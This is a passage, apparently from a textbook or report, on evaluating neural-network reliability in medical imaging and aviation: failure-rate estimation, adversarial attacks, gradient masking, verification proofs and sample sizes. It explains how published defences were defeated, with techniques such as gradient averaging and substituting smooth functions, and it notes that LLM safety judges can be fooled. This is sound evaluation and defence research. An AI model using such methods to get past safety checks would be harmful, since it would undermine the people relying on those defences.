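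Even a correct value of a would apply only to the period in which it was measured. The attacker can change it the next day, for instance after learning that the attack works or that an insurer has begun to rely on the network. Biggio and colleagues conclude that designers can't predict how many attacks a classifier will face, or of what kind, and should instead run a "what-if" analysis, in which they choose a threat model, simulate the attack, and measure the damage.

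One study tested spam filters against a simulated spammer, using 10,000 emails for training and 10,000 for testing. The spammer knew the filter's weights and could add or disguise a limited number of words in each message. With no words changed, this is an ordinary test, which doesn't measure how many changes a filter can withstand. After 30 to 50 changes per message, depending on the filter, all the spam got through.

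Another problem with treating an attacker as a source of random inputs is that ordinary statistics assume each input is an independent draw. Under that assumption, a mistake that happens once in a million draws stays rare. But *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes that an attacker can search for a single input that causes a mistake and then send it repeatedly.

### Estimating rare failures

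The ordinary failure rate p is measurable in principle, but measuring a low one takes many tests. The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo sampling, draws inputs at random from the operational profile and counts the failures. If the network fails once in a million uses, a million draws will produce one failure on average. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a carmaker that would have to drive at least 100 million miles to have reasonable confidence in a rate of fewer than one crash per 100 million miles. Several techniques get more information from each test.

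Importance sampling means testing more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for it afterwards. The correction is the reweighting that testers need after building a test set with too many positive scans. If P(x) is the probability of an input in use and Q(x) its probability in the test, each failure counts with the weight W = P(x)/Q(x), and the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σₜ Wₜ · cₜ

where cₜ is 1 if test t ended in failure and 0 otherwise. In words: add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of tests.

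Suppose 1% of the hospital's scans come from an old portable machine, and the testers suspect the network reads its scans badly. They take 5,000 scans from the portable machine and 5,000 from all the others. A failure on a portable scan then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a failure on any other scan has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the network fails on 50 portable scans and one other, the estimated failure rate is (50 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98)/10,000, or about 0.03%. At the same failure rates, a plain sample of 10,000 scans would have included only about 100 portable ones and produced about three failures on average.

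The estimate in this example depends heavily on the one failure outside the suspected group, which contributes twice as much as the other fifty together. If the testers had happened not to draw it, they would have reported 0.01%, a third of the figure. Importance sampling works well if the testers have guessed correctly where the failures are, but a wrong guess will usually make the system look too safe.

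Multilevel splitting finds the failures step by step, without a prior guess. The method dates from 1951, and *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to estimate how often random noise makes a network misread a given image. It needs a measure of how close each noisy copy of the image comes to failure. The paper uses the network's score for the best wrong class minus its score for the right class, so a copy fails when the difference reaches zero.

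1. Draw 10,000 random disturbances and compute the score of each.
2. Find the score that only the top tenth reach. This is the first level, and the probability of reaching it is about 0.1.
3. Discard the other 9,000 disturbances and copy the remaining 1,000 at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level or outside the permitted noise. The copies drift apart and become a new sample of the disturbances above the level.
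5. Use the new scores to set the next level, and repeat until the level reaches zero.
6. Multiply the fractions from all the rounds.

If it takes six rounds and a tenth of the copies pass each time, the probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Each round only requires estimating a probability of one in ten.

How much computation the method saves over plain sampling depends on how rare the failures are. At these settings, each round runs the network about 10 million times. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million takes six rounds, or about 60 million runs, and plain sampling could measure it reasonably well with that many. A rate of one in a trillion takes twelve rounds, or about 120 million runs, whereas plain sampling would need a trillion runs to expect a single failure.

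Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that the network could violate 172 of the 500 properties it was supposed to satisfy. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, and typically took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

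Splitting needs a graded score, but some systems only pass or fail. Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay upright. The fully trained robot fell about once in 110,000 attempts, and an attempt without a fall didn't show how close the robot had come to falling. The researchers trained a second network to predict failure from the starting position. To get enough examples of falls, they used existing training records of earlier versions of the robot, which fell more often. They then chose starting positions for importance sampling based on the network's predictions.

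To estimate the robot's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, this method needed 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000, or 34 times fewer. For a simulated car, it needed 750 instead of 11,000, or 14 times fewer. The reduction was much larger for finding a single failure, which took 3,100 times fewer attempts for the robot and 198 times fewer for the car. The difference is large because a search ends at the first failure of any kind, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure that matters.

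A predictor trained on weaker versions of a system can miss a failure that only the finished version has. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will then often be too low. They suggest also running plain sampling, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. This helps only if the missed failures are common enough for plain sampling to find. Their "adversary" also stays within the distribution of starting positions that the system would meet in use. Although the method is called adversarial, it estimates p and gives no information about s or a.

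### Adding up local failures

These techniques often give a failure probability for a small region, such as the noisy versions of one image. Zhao and colleagues combine such local figures into a failure rate for the whole system. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and compute

p = Σᵢ wᵢ · pᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of actual use that falls in cell i and pᵢ is the probability of failure within that cell. In words: weight each cell's failure probability by how often the system will be there, and add up the results.

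Their main example uses points on a square, each with one of two labels. They compare the labels to red and green traffic lights, where reading red as green is the dangerous error. The two closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so they divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, which is small enough that each should contain only one correct label. They estimated each wᵢ by smoothing the distribution of the known points, and each pᵢ by testing random points inside the cell.

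The average failure probability per cell was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile, which is how often inputs fall in each cell during use, raised it to 0.49%. The unweighted figure was too favourable because the network made most of its errors near the border between the two labels, where inputs were also most common.

The result is still less than a third of the 1.8% error on the ordinary test set. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is robust, but part of the gap may come from how they label cells that contain no known points. They count the network's most frequent answer in such a cell as correct, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no failures there. They admit this is a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label suspicious regions.

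Their upper confidence limit of 0.4899% also looks too low. It is barely above the estimate, and if the variance they list is right, their formula gives about 0.88%. They may have listed standard deviations in the variance column or left out a square root.

A bigger obstacle is the number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of pixels. At 250 cells per side, even the three-pixel X-ray would need 15.6 million. For real photographs, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most heavily used cells. On CIFAR-10 they tested 23,000 cells at almost seven seconds each, which took about 43 hours. They estimated a failure rate of 23.4%, compared with 8.5% on the ordinary test set, but gave no confidence limit. The method is most useful for showing that an evaluator has to know how the system will be used, which answers are correct, and how inputs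 vary within a small region.

### Blurred pathology slides

Hospital images suffer from blur and bad lighting far more often than from deliberate tampering. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, July 2026) tests two networks on accidental disturbances like these. The networks sort bowel tissue images from PathMNIST, a public collection of 107,180 images, into nine classes. The smaller network, ResNet-18, correctly classified 90.68% of the undisturbed test images. The table gives the probabilistic robustness under four of the disturbances.

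| Disturbance | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Brightness, two directions | 62.84% and 76.83% | 67.91% and 77.03% |
| Colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but hardly better under motion blur and slightly worse under changes in saturation. Accuracy on clean images was therefore a poor predictor of accuracy under blur.

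The study tested only two networks, both of the same family, on one collection of images. The networks' errors were misclassified tissues, and the study does not establish which of these errors would harm a patient. It also doesn't report what share of clinical images is as blurred as the test images, so the 40.20% can't be converted into a failure rate for clinical use.

The attack formula also works for blur, with a as the share of blurred images. The study follows the PRBench protocol, which counts only images that the network classified correctly before they were blurred, so ResNet-18 would be right on about 36% of all motion-blurred images. If 1% of a laboratory's images were that blurred, the overall error would rise only from 9.3% to 9.9%, and if 10% were, it would rise to 14.7%. The laboratory can measure the share of blurred images by looking at a sample, which it can't do for attacked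 images, and blur won't get worse because someone discovers that it causes errors.

### Do worst-case tests matter without an attacker?

Many reliability engineers think researchers have paid too much attention to the worst case. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary, especially for large models in benign environments. Safety engineers have always accepted some risk and checked whether it is below a limit. By that standard, a harmful disturbance matters little if it will occur once in a thousand years. A worst-case test doesn't distinguish a network for which one disturbance in a million is harmful from one for which half are, although the second is far more dangerous in ordinary use.

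Security researchers reply that an average over ordinary cases gives no guarantee against an attacker, who in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* deliberately moves the inputs towards unusual cases. Webb and colleagues, who developed their method to assess reliability, concede that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest harmful input may matter more than how common such inputs are. They also acknowledge that their method may miss harmful inputs if they are rare enough.

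The engineers estimate p and the security researchers estimate s, and both are right about the part of the formula they study. Zhao makes a similar distinction, connecting worst-case robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety. The distinction is hard to maintain in a hospital, because a missed collapsed lung puts the patient in the same danger whether noise or tampering caused the error.

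The value of a remains in dispute, and no test of the network can support the term "benign", which is a claim about people. The engineers' position is reasonable for a network that receives images straight from the scanner, in a department where nobody gains from a wrong answer, but much weaker for one that approves insurance claims, where the person who sends the image also receives the money. The invented hospital has 50 ordinary misses a year, so attacks would add less than a tenth to the total only if people successfully altered fewer than five scans a year. To justify leaving out worst-case tests, the hospital would need evidence that attacks are this rare, drawn from access logs, image fingerprints and knowledge of who stands to gain.

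## What attacks and proofs can establish

A hospital that needs worst-case tests can attack its network or try to prove that no attack within the budget would work. A successful attack shows that the network can be made to fail on that scan, and anyone can rerun the altered scan to confirm it. A failed attack is less conclusive, because the attacker may have used a poor method or stopped too early. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

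Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on true adversarial accuracy, and the share of inputs proved safe is a lower bound. Suppose testers attack 1,000 scans of collapsed lungs and fail to fool the network on 300 of them. A verification program then proves 120 of those 300 safe. The true adversarial accuracy lies between 12% and 30%, because the other 180 of the 300 remain undecided. *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, 2021) plots results as bars, with the top set by an attack and the bottom by a proof.

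For the three-pixel classifier, the two bounds are equal. The absolute values of its weights add up to 6, so a budget of ε can lower the score from 0.2 by at most 6ε. An attack succeeds once ε exceeds 0.2/6, or about 0.033, and no smaller change can work. *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Ruan and Huang, 2020) applies the same division to deep networks, dividing the network's margin by the fastest rate at which the margin can change near the input. This gives a radius within which the answer stays the same. In a deep network that rate varies from place to place, and if the search for the fastest rate misses the steepest spot, the calculated radius is too large.

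### How a defence can hide its gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients don't help an attacker find harmful changes to its input, even though such changes exist. It can make a weak network look robust.

For example, suppose the three-pixel classifier turns its score into a probability of collapsed lung with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and its designer multiplies every score by 1,000. The scan's score rises from 0.2 to 200, and the probability is now within about 10⁻⁸⁷ of 1, so a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then both zero, so projected gradient descent never changes the image. A tester would record that the scan withstood the attack. But multiplying the scores by 1,000 changes no decision, so the new classifier still misclassifies the altered scan that the old one got wrong.

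In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a published network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The network's gradient was zero at almost every pixel. When they divided its scores by a constant, a gradient-based attack became much more effective.

Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defences had masked their gradients, and a way round each:

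- Some defences included a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. The attackers ran the real defence forwards but put a smooth substitute in its place when they computed the gradient.
- Others changed the image or the network at random, so that the gradient differed each time. The attackers averaged it over many random draws.
- A few passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit. The attackers rewrote the problem in different variables to avoid the chain.

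Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine resisted white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke one of these partly and the other six completely, reducing the accuracy of those six to between 0% and 9%. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples. One of them still got 47% of CIFAR-10 images right under attack, and the attacks did not disprove the claims made for it.

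Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

A strong attack should produce none of these results, so any of them is a reason to distrust the test. Researchers soon began to report that a defence was sound because it showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of them and still mask its gradients, because the signs don't cover every case of masking.

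### Thirteen more defences

Designers were meanwhile starting to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are built to defeat one particular defence. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below what their designers had reported. The researchers picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so these are not a random sample, but they reported the results for every defence they picked. All the designers who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

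The k-Winners-Take-All defence was designed to mask its gradients. It kept the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are largest, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is useless a short distance away. Its designers attacked it with 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy for the version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image, which smoothed out these changes and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training would have done better without the defence.

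Another defence tried to detect altered images by adding noise to every image and checking how much the network's scores changed. Its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made altered images whose scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none. A hospital that buys a detector should therefore ask whether the seller's catch rate was measured against attackers who knew how the detector worked.

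The attacks needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defenses' designers had mostly reused adaptive attacks from earlier papers without tailoring them to the new defenses, and concluded that this tailoring cannot be automated.

### A standard test

Croce and Hein automated part of the testing of defences with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and doesn't require the tester to choose any settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. A third looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the network's answer. The last, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 networks from 35 papers and measured lower accuracy than published in all but two cases. For 13 networks the difference was more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack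 as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest attack possible.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers accept that adaptive attacks, by definition, can't be standardised. They restrict the kinds of network they admit, invite outsiders to attack the entries, and want to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each.

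In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard, the newest of them from 2024. The best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, gets 93.6% of ordinary images right and 75.28% when an attacker can change each brightness value by up to 8/255 (about 0.03). Accuracy under attack has risen from 47% in 2018, but an attacker can still make the best network fail on about a quarter of the images. The table gives averages for three groups of networks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The last column compares each network with the same design trained normally, where Bunzel could find a figure for it.

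| Images and budget | Networks | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

If adversarial training raised the hypothetical X-ray network's miss rate for collapsed lungs from 5% to 10%, the network would miss 50 more cases a year at the hospital. The training would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 50 successful attacks a year.

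The record deserves some suspicion. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set it in *MeanSparse* by adding a technique of the same name to a network that had already scored 73.71%. The technique replaces values close to their average with the average, to remove small variations an attacker could exploit. No gradient passes through the flattened values, so Amini and colleagues add the technique only after training. Steps without a gradient also masked the gradients in several broken defences. Square Attack gives some protection against being misled by masked gradients, and the doubt concerns only the 1.6 points that MeanSparse added.

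A perfect score is probably out of reach too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people correctly labelled images altered by AutoAttack only about 90% of the time, because about one in ten no longer fitted its original label. It also estimated that bringing a network to human level with the methods of the time would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips.

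Small changes to photographs are the easy case. The tester knows what counts as an error, how much the attacker may change and how to search. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that tests of chatbots lack all of this:

- "Harmful" has no formal definition, so testers often ask another language model to judge the answers, and an attacker may be able to fool the judge as well.
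- The attacker can write anything, so there is no budget.
- Text can't change by a thousandth of a word, which makes gradients much less useful, and people have found stronger attacks by hand than programs have.
- Companies update their models without announcement, so nobody can repeat a test on the same system.

Others reply that newer models are clearly harder to attack, and that researchers have moved from a toy problem to a real one. Rando and colleagues accept that typical attacks now fail more often but see little improvement in the worst case. A chatbot that reads scans and writes reports would be harder for a hospital to test than the image classifier it replaced.

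### Tests of medical networks

Tests of medical networks have been weaker than those on the leaderboard. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 papers that attacked chest X-ray networks. Each paper used only one collection of X-rays, and nine tested only one network design. Most used attacks that can be strong, but ran them for few steps with small budgets. Only two tested a strong defence.

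They also argued that medicine needs different measures, because one X-ray can show several diseases, radiologists disagree about the labels, and some confusions do more harm than others. They compared networks, most of them ready-made, that had been trained on different X-ray collections, and scored each by its most probable disease and by its three most probable. When the networks were attacked on one large collection, the one trained on that collection did best by the first measure, with about 15% right, while one trained on another collection got about 1.4%. By the second measure, a network trained on three collections together did best.

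Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of 100% success against chest X-ray networks are "far from true", but their own results suggest that their attack was too weak to support this. When they raised the budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, accuracy by the first measure rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a strong attack can't do worse with it. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that their 25 steps were too few. Another sign of weakness is that the white-box attack on the network trained on three collections left it with 4.78% accuracy, while attacks transferred from other networks left it with about 2.4%. Their main comparison also used a budget of only 1/255, about a fifth of what Finlayson and colleagues used to reduce a chest X-ray network's accuracy to 0%.

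The study is good evidence that the choice of data and measure can change the networks' ranking, but it does little to show that any of them is robust.

A newer study, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), has a similar problem. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues attacked a network that judges whether a person could see a faint object in a CT scan of a plastic test block. Adversarial training cut the success rate of one well-known attack from 52% to 7%, with no measurable loss in ordinary performance. But this attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change it makes to the image. It searches for the smallest change that works, so it should have fooled the undefended network nearly every time. A simple one-step attack fooled that network up to 75% of the time. Balli and colleagues had to convert the network's continuous score into four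 classes before they could attack it, which may have made the gradient less useful to the stronger attack. The fall to 7% may therefore partly reflect a weak attack. After the training, the one-step attack still succeeded about 60% of the time with the size of the change limited to 0.1.

### Proving it with intervals

A proof has to cover every permitted change to the input, including those nobody has tried. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take.

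Take a network with two pixels, a and b, and two neurons, the units that make up a layer. Each neuron computes a sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.9)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.2

A positive score again means "collapsed lung". For a scan with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.1 and the score is 0.3. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1.

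1. Pixel a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and pixel b between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The difference a − b is lowest at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and highest at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. The sum a + b − 0.9 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3.
4. The score is at least 0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 and at most 0.4 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.6.

The lower end is negative, so the calculation proves nothing. A positive lower end would have proved the answer safe for infinitely many altered scans. The negative value doesn't reveal an attack either, because −0.1 combines h₁ = 0, which requires a = 0.5, with h₂ = 0.3, which requires a = 0.7, and no scan has both values of a.

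Interval bounds ignore such conflicts, and the error grows from layer to layer. In this network they can prove the scan safe only for budgets below 0.075, although no attack works until the budget reaches 0.15.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch-and-bound verification removes the conflicts by dividing the problem into cases. At a budget of 0.1, the first neuron's sum is never negative, so h₁ is always a − b. Only the second neuron can be either off (zero) or on.

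If it is off, the score is a − b + 0.2, which is at least 0.2. If it is on, the score is (a − b) − (a + b − 0.9) + 0.2, or 1.1 − 2b. Pixel b is at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, so the scan is safe.

Every undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The "bound" part of the method keeps the number down. The program computes bounds for each case, drops any case whose lower bound is positive, and splits only the rest. Modern programs also use sloping lines instead of plain intervals to track how the neurons depend on the same pixels.

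In 2020, Xu and colleagues wrote that solvers of this family could handle only a few hundred neurons, but the tools have improved a good deal since then. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared them every year since 2020, and α,β-CROWN, a program that combines branch and bound with sloping lines, won each round from 2021 to 2025. Recent rounds have included classifiers for CIFAR-100 and reduced ImageNet photographs, small vision transformers (a newer design), and VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, which makes them somewhat easier than the network's size suggests.

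Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight. Wicker trained networks that hold a range of possible values for each weight instead of a single value, and proved up to 50% of CIFAR-10 images safe against perturbations of up to 1/255, an eighth of the leaderboard's limit.

### Proof by adding noise

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network, so it works at any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described its standard form in 2019. The user makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the network f on all of them and takes the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and its answer can't change within a radius

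R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and must be above one half.
- Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve below which a fraction p of the curve lies.

An attacker has to move the image further when the copies are noisier or agree more often. With noise of 0.5 and a probability of 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

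In the previous section, a flat boundary lay about 2.3σ away when 1% of the noisy copies fell on the wrong side. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so with any other shape the smoothed classifier's answer holds to at least that distance.

The radius measures the overall change to an image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image changes equally, a radius of 1.16 allows only about 0.005 per pixel. The attack on the medical classifiers changed pixels by up to 0.02, which can produce an overall change of 4.5. Certifying a radius of 4.5 at the same probability would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.9, nearly twice the whole range from black to white. That much noise would make an X-ray unreadable.

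The user also has to estimate p from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the user can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. At 100,000 copies per image, the invented hospital would have to run its network ten billion times a year. Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the network has to classify noisy images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5.

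### Aircraft collision avoidance

Proofs have worked best on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The output is one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

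With so few inputs, engineers can write down what the networks must do. One rule is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove that 42 of the networks follow this rule. For some other rules, the program found exact situations in which a network broke the rule, and an engineer could replay them. The verification competition has since regularly used the same networks for its test problems, and the leading programs solve nearly all of these problems within two minutes each.

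These proofs are more useful than a certificate for a photograph because they cover every situation in a region of flight, including those no tester tried. In similar work on a vertical collision-avoidance system with four inputs, Wicker computed a lower bound on the probability that a network never issues an advisory to descend steeply where that would be dangerous.

An engineer can describe "straight ahead and approaching" with a few ranges of numbers, but nobody can describe a collapsed lung in an X-ray with ranges for 50,176 pixel values. If someone could, a hospital wouldn't need to train a network to detect one. The closest available rule is that the network's answer should stay the same when a given scan changes slightly.

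### The limits of a proof

A certificate covers only the changes it specifies. One for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel gives no protection against a patch on the lens, a rotated image or a swapped file. Attackers can exploit this limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues built to defeat certified defences. The attack makes changes that are larger than the certificate allows but look natural, such as smooth shifts in colour and shading. These changes are chosen so that the network misclassifies the image and keeps giving the same wrong answer under small further changes. The altered image therefore gets a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

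A wrong answer can also be certified when there is no attacker, because a certificate shows that an answer is stable and gives no evidence that it is right. The hypothetical network misses 50 collapsed lungs each year, and all 50 of those wrong answers could be certified.

Proofs of this kind also hold only around the inputs that someone has checked. Even if a developer certifies 80% of the test scans, a new patient's scan has no certificate until the hospital computes one. If that certificate's radius is larger than any change an attacker could have made, the attacker can't have altered the answer. But the share of scans that can be certified, like ordinary accuracy, can be lower at the hospital if its patients differ from those in the test set.

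Finally, most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216 because the format can't represent 16,777,217. If a network adds 16,777,216 to a pixel brightness between 0 and 1 and then subtracts it, exact arithmetic gives back the original brightness, but 32-bit arithmetic gives 0. A property proved for the exact calculation can therefore fail when the network runs on a computer.

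Even ordinary rounding can make a verifier's proof wrong. In 2020, Jia and Rinard produced altered images that fooled networks after a verifier had reported a proof that no such images existed. They started from images so close to the limit of what the verifier would accept that rounding errors changed the result. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It also has to allow for the order in which the computer adds the numbers, which affects the rounding and may differ between the machine that ran the proof and the one that runs the network in a hospital.

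## How much testing a low failure rate requires

Attacks and proofs concern changes to an input. To learn how often a network fails on the inputs it normally receives, testers have to run it on a sample of them and count the failures. The lower the failure rate they hope to demonstrate, the larger the sample has to be, even if the network never fails during the tests.

### A test without a failure

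Suppose a network misses a fraction p of collapsed lungs. It gets one right with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less, a network this bad would rarely survive the test, so a tester who sees n correct answers and no miss can rule out p with 95% confidence. The smallest n that will do comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so

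n ≈ 3/p

To show that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about three thousand trials without a failure. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three.

Suppose the invented hospital wants to show that its network misses fewer than one collapsed lung in 1,000, fifty times better than the 5% assumed so far. The network has to read about 3,000 scans of collapsed lungs without a miss. Only one scan in a hundred shows the condition, so the hospital has to collect 300,000 scans, which takes three years. Showing that the network meets the SIL 1 limit of one miss in about 11,400 would take 34 years.

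A network also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A network that misses exactly one in 1,000 passes only 5% of the time, as intended. A network ten times better, missing one in 10,000, still fails about a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a network can miss no more than about one in 58,000.

The 95% is the minimum probability that a network whose failure rate is above the target would fail the test. It is not the probability that this particular network meets the target, which also depends on how probable that was before testing.

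### What one miss does

If the network misses one of the 3,000, its observed miss rate is a third of the target, but the tester can no longer claim to have met the target. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, give the exact calculation as part of a method for testing control software that a vendor supplies without revealing how it works. After k failures in N trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only δ:

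p_max = B₁₋δ(k + 1, N − k)

Here B is the quantile function of the beta distribution, which most statistics programs include, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The table shows the formula's results for the X-ray network.

| Misses | Upper limit after 3,000 collapsed lungs | Collapsed lungs needed to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 630 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 | 6,300 |
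| 3 | 1 in 390 | 7,750 |

GS and colleagues avoid the simpler textbook formula, based on the bell curve, because it is unreliable for rates near zero. When a test finds no failures, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which would imply that the network never fails.

The last column is valid only if the tester fixes the number of scans in advance. A tester who plans for 3,000, sees one miss and continues to 4,740 has given the network two chances to pass. A network that misses exactly one in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Ray and Thakkar (2026) discuss this problem in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* and use a somewhat wider limit that stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

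### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. GS and colleagues can ensure this by resetting their simulator before each run, but repeated scans of the same patient aren't independent. If the 3,000 scans came from 1,000 people with three scans each, the network would tend to get all three of a person's scans right or all three wrong. In the worst case, the 3,000 scans would provide only as much evidence as 1,000 independent scans, enough to show a miss rate below one in 333.

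The system must also stay the same. If the developers retrain the network after 2,000 clean results, those results came from a network that the hospital no longer uses.

The test inputs have to be representative of the operational profile, the mix of inputs the system will meet in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that scores 94% or 86% depending on the mix of cats and dogs in the test. Collapsed lungs vary from obvious to faint, and a test on 3,000 obvious ones would show very little about the failure rate in use. A hospital could collect its 3,000 cases in about five weeks by drawing on thirty hospitals, but the result would describe the average across the thirty, which may differ from its own rate.

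Finally, the labels must be more accurate than the network is required to be. Suppose the radiologists who label the scans overlook one collapsed lung in 200 and mark those scans as clear, and the network, trained on similar labels, misses the same ones. Those scans are not among the 3,000 labelled positives, so the network passes the test without a miss. But its true miss rate is at least 0.5%, five times the limit the test appears to establish.

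### A million years of testing

Aviation software has to meet far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA engineers, worked out the consequences in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

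10 / (−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

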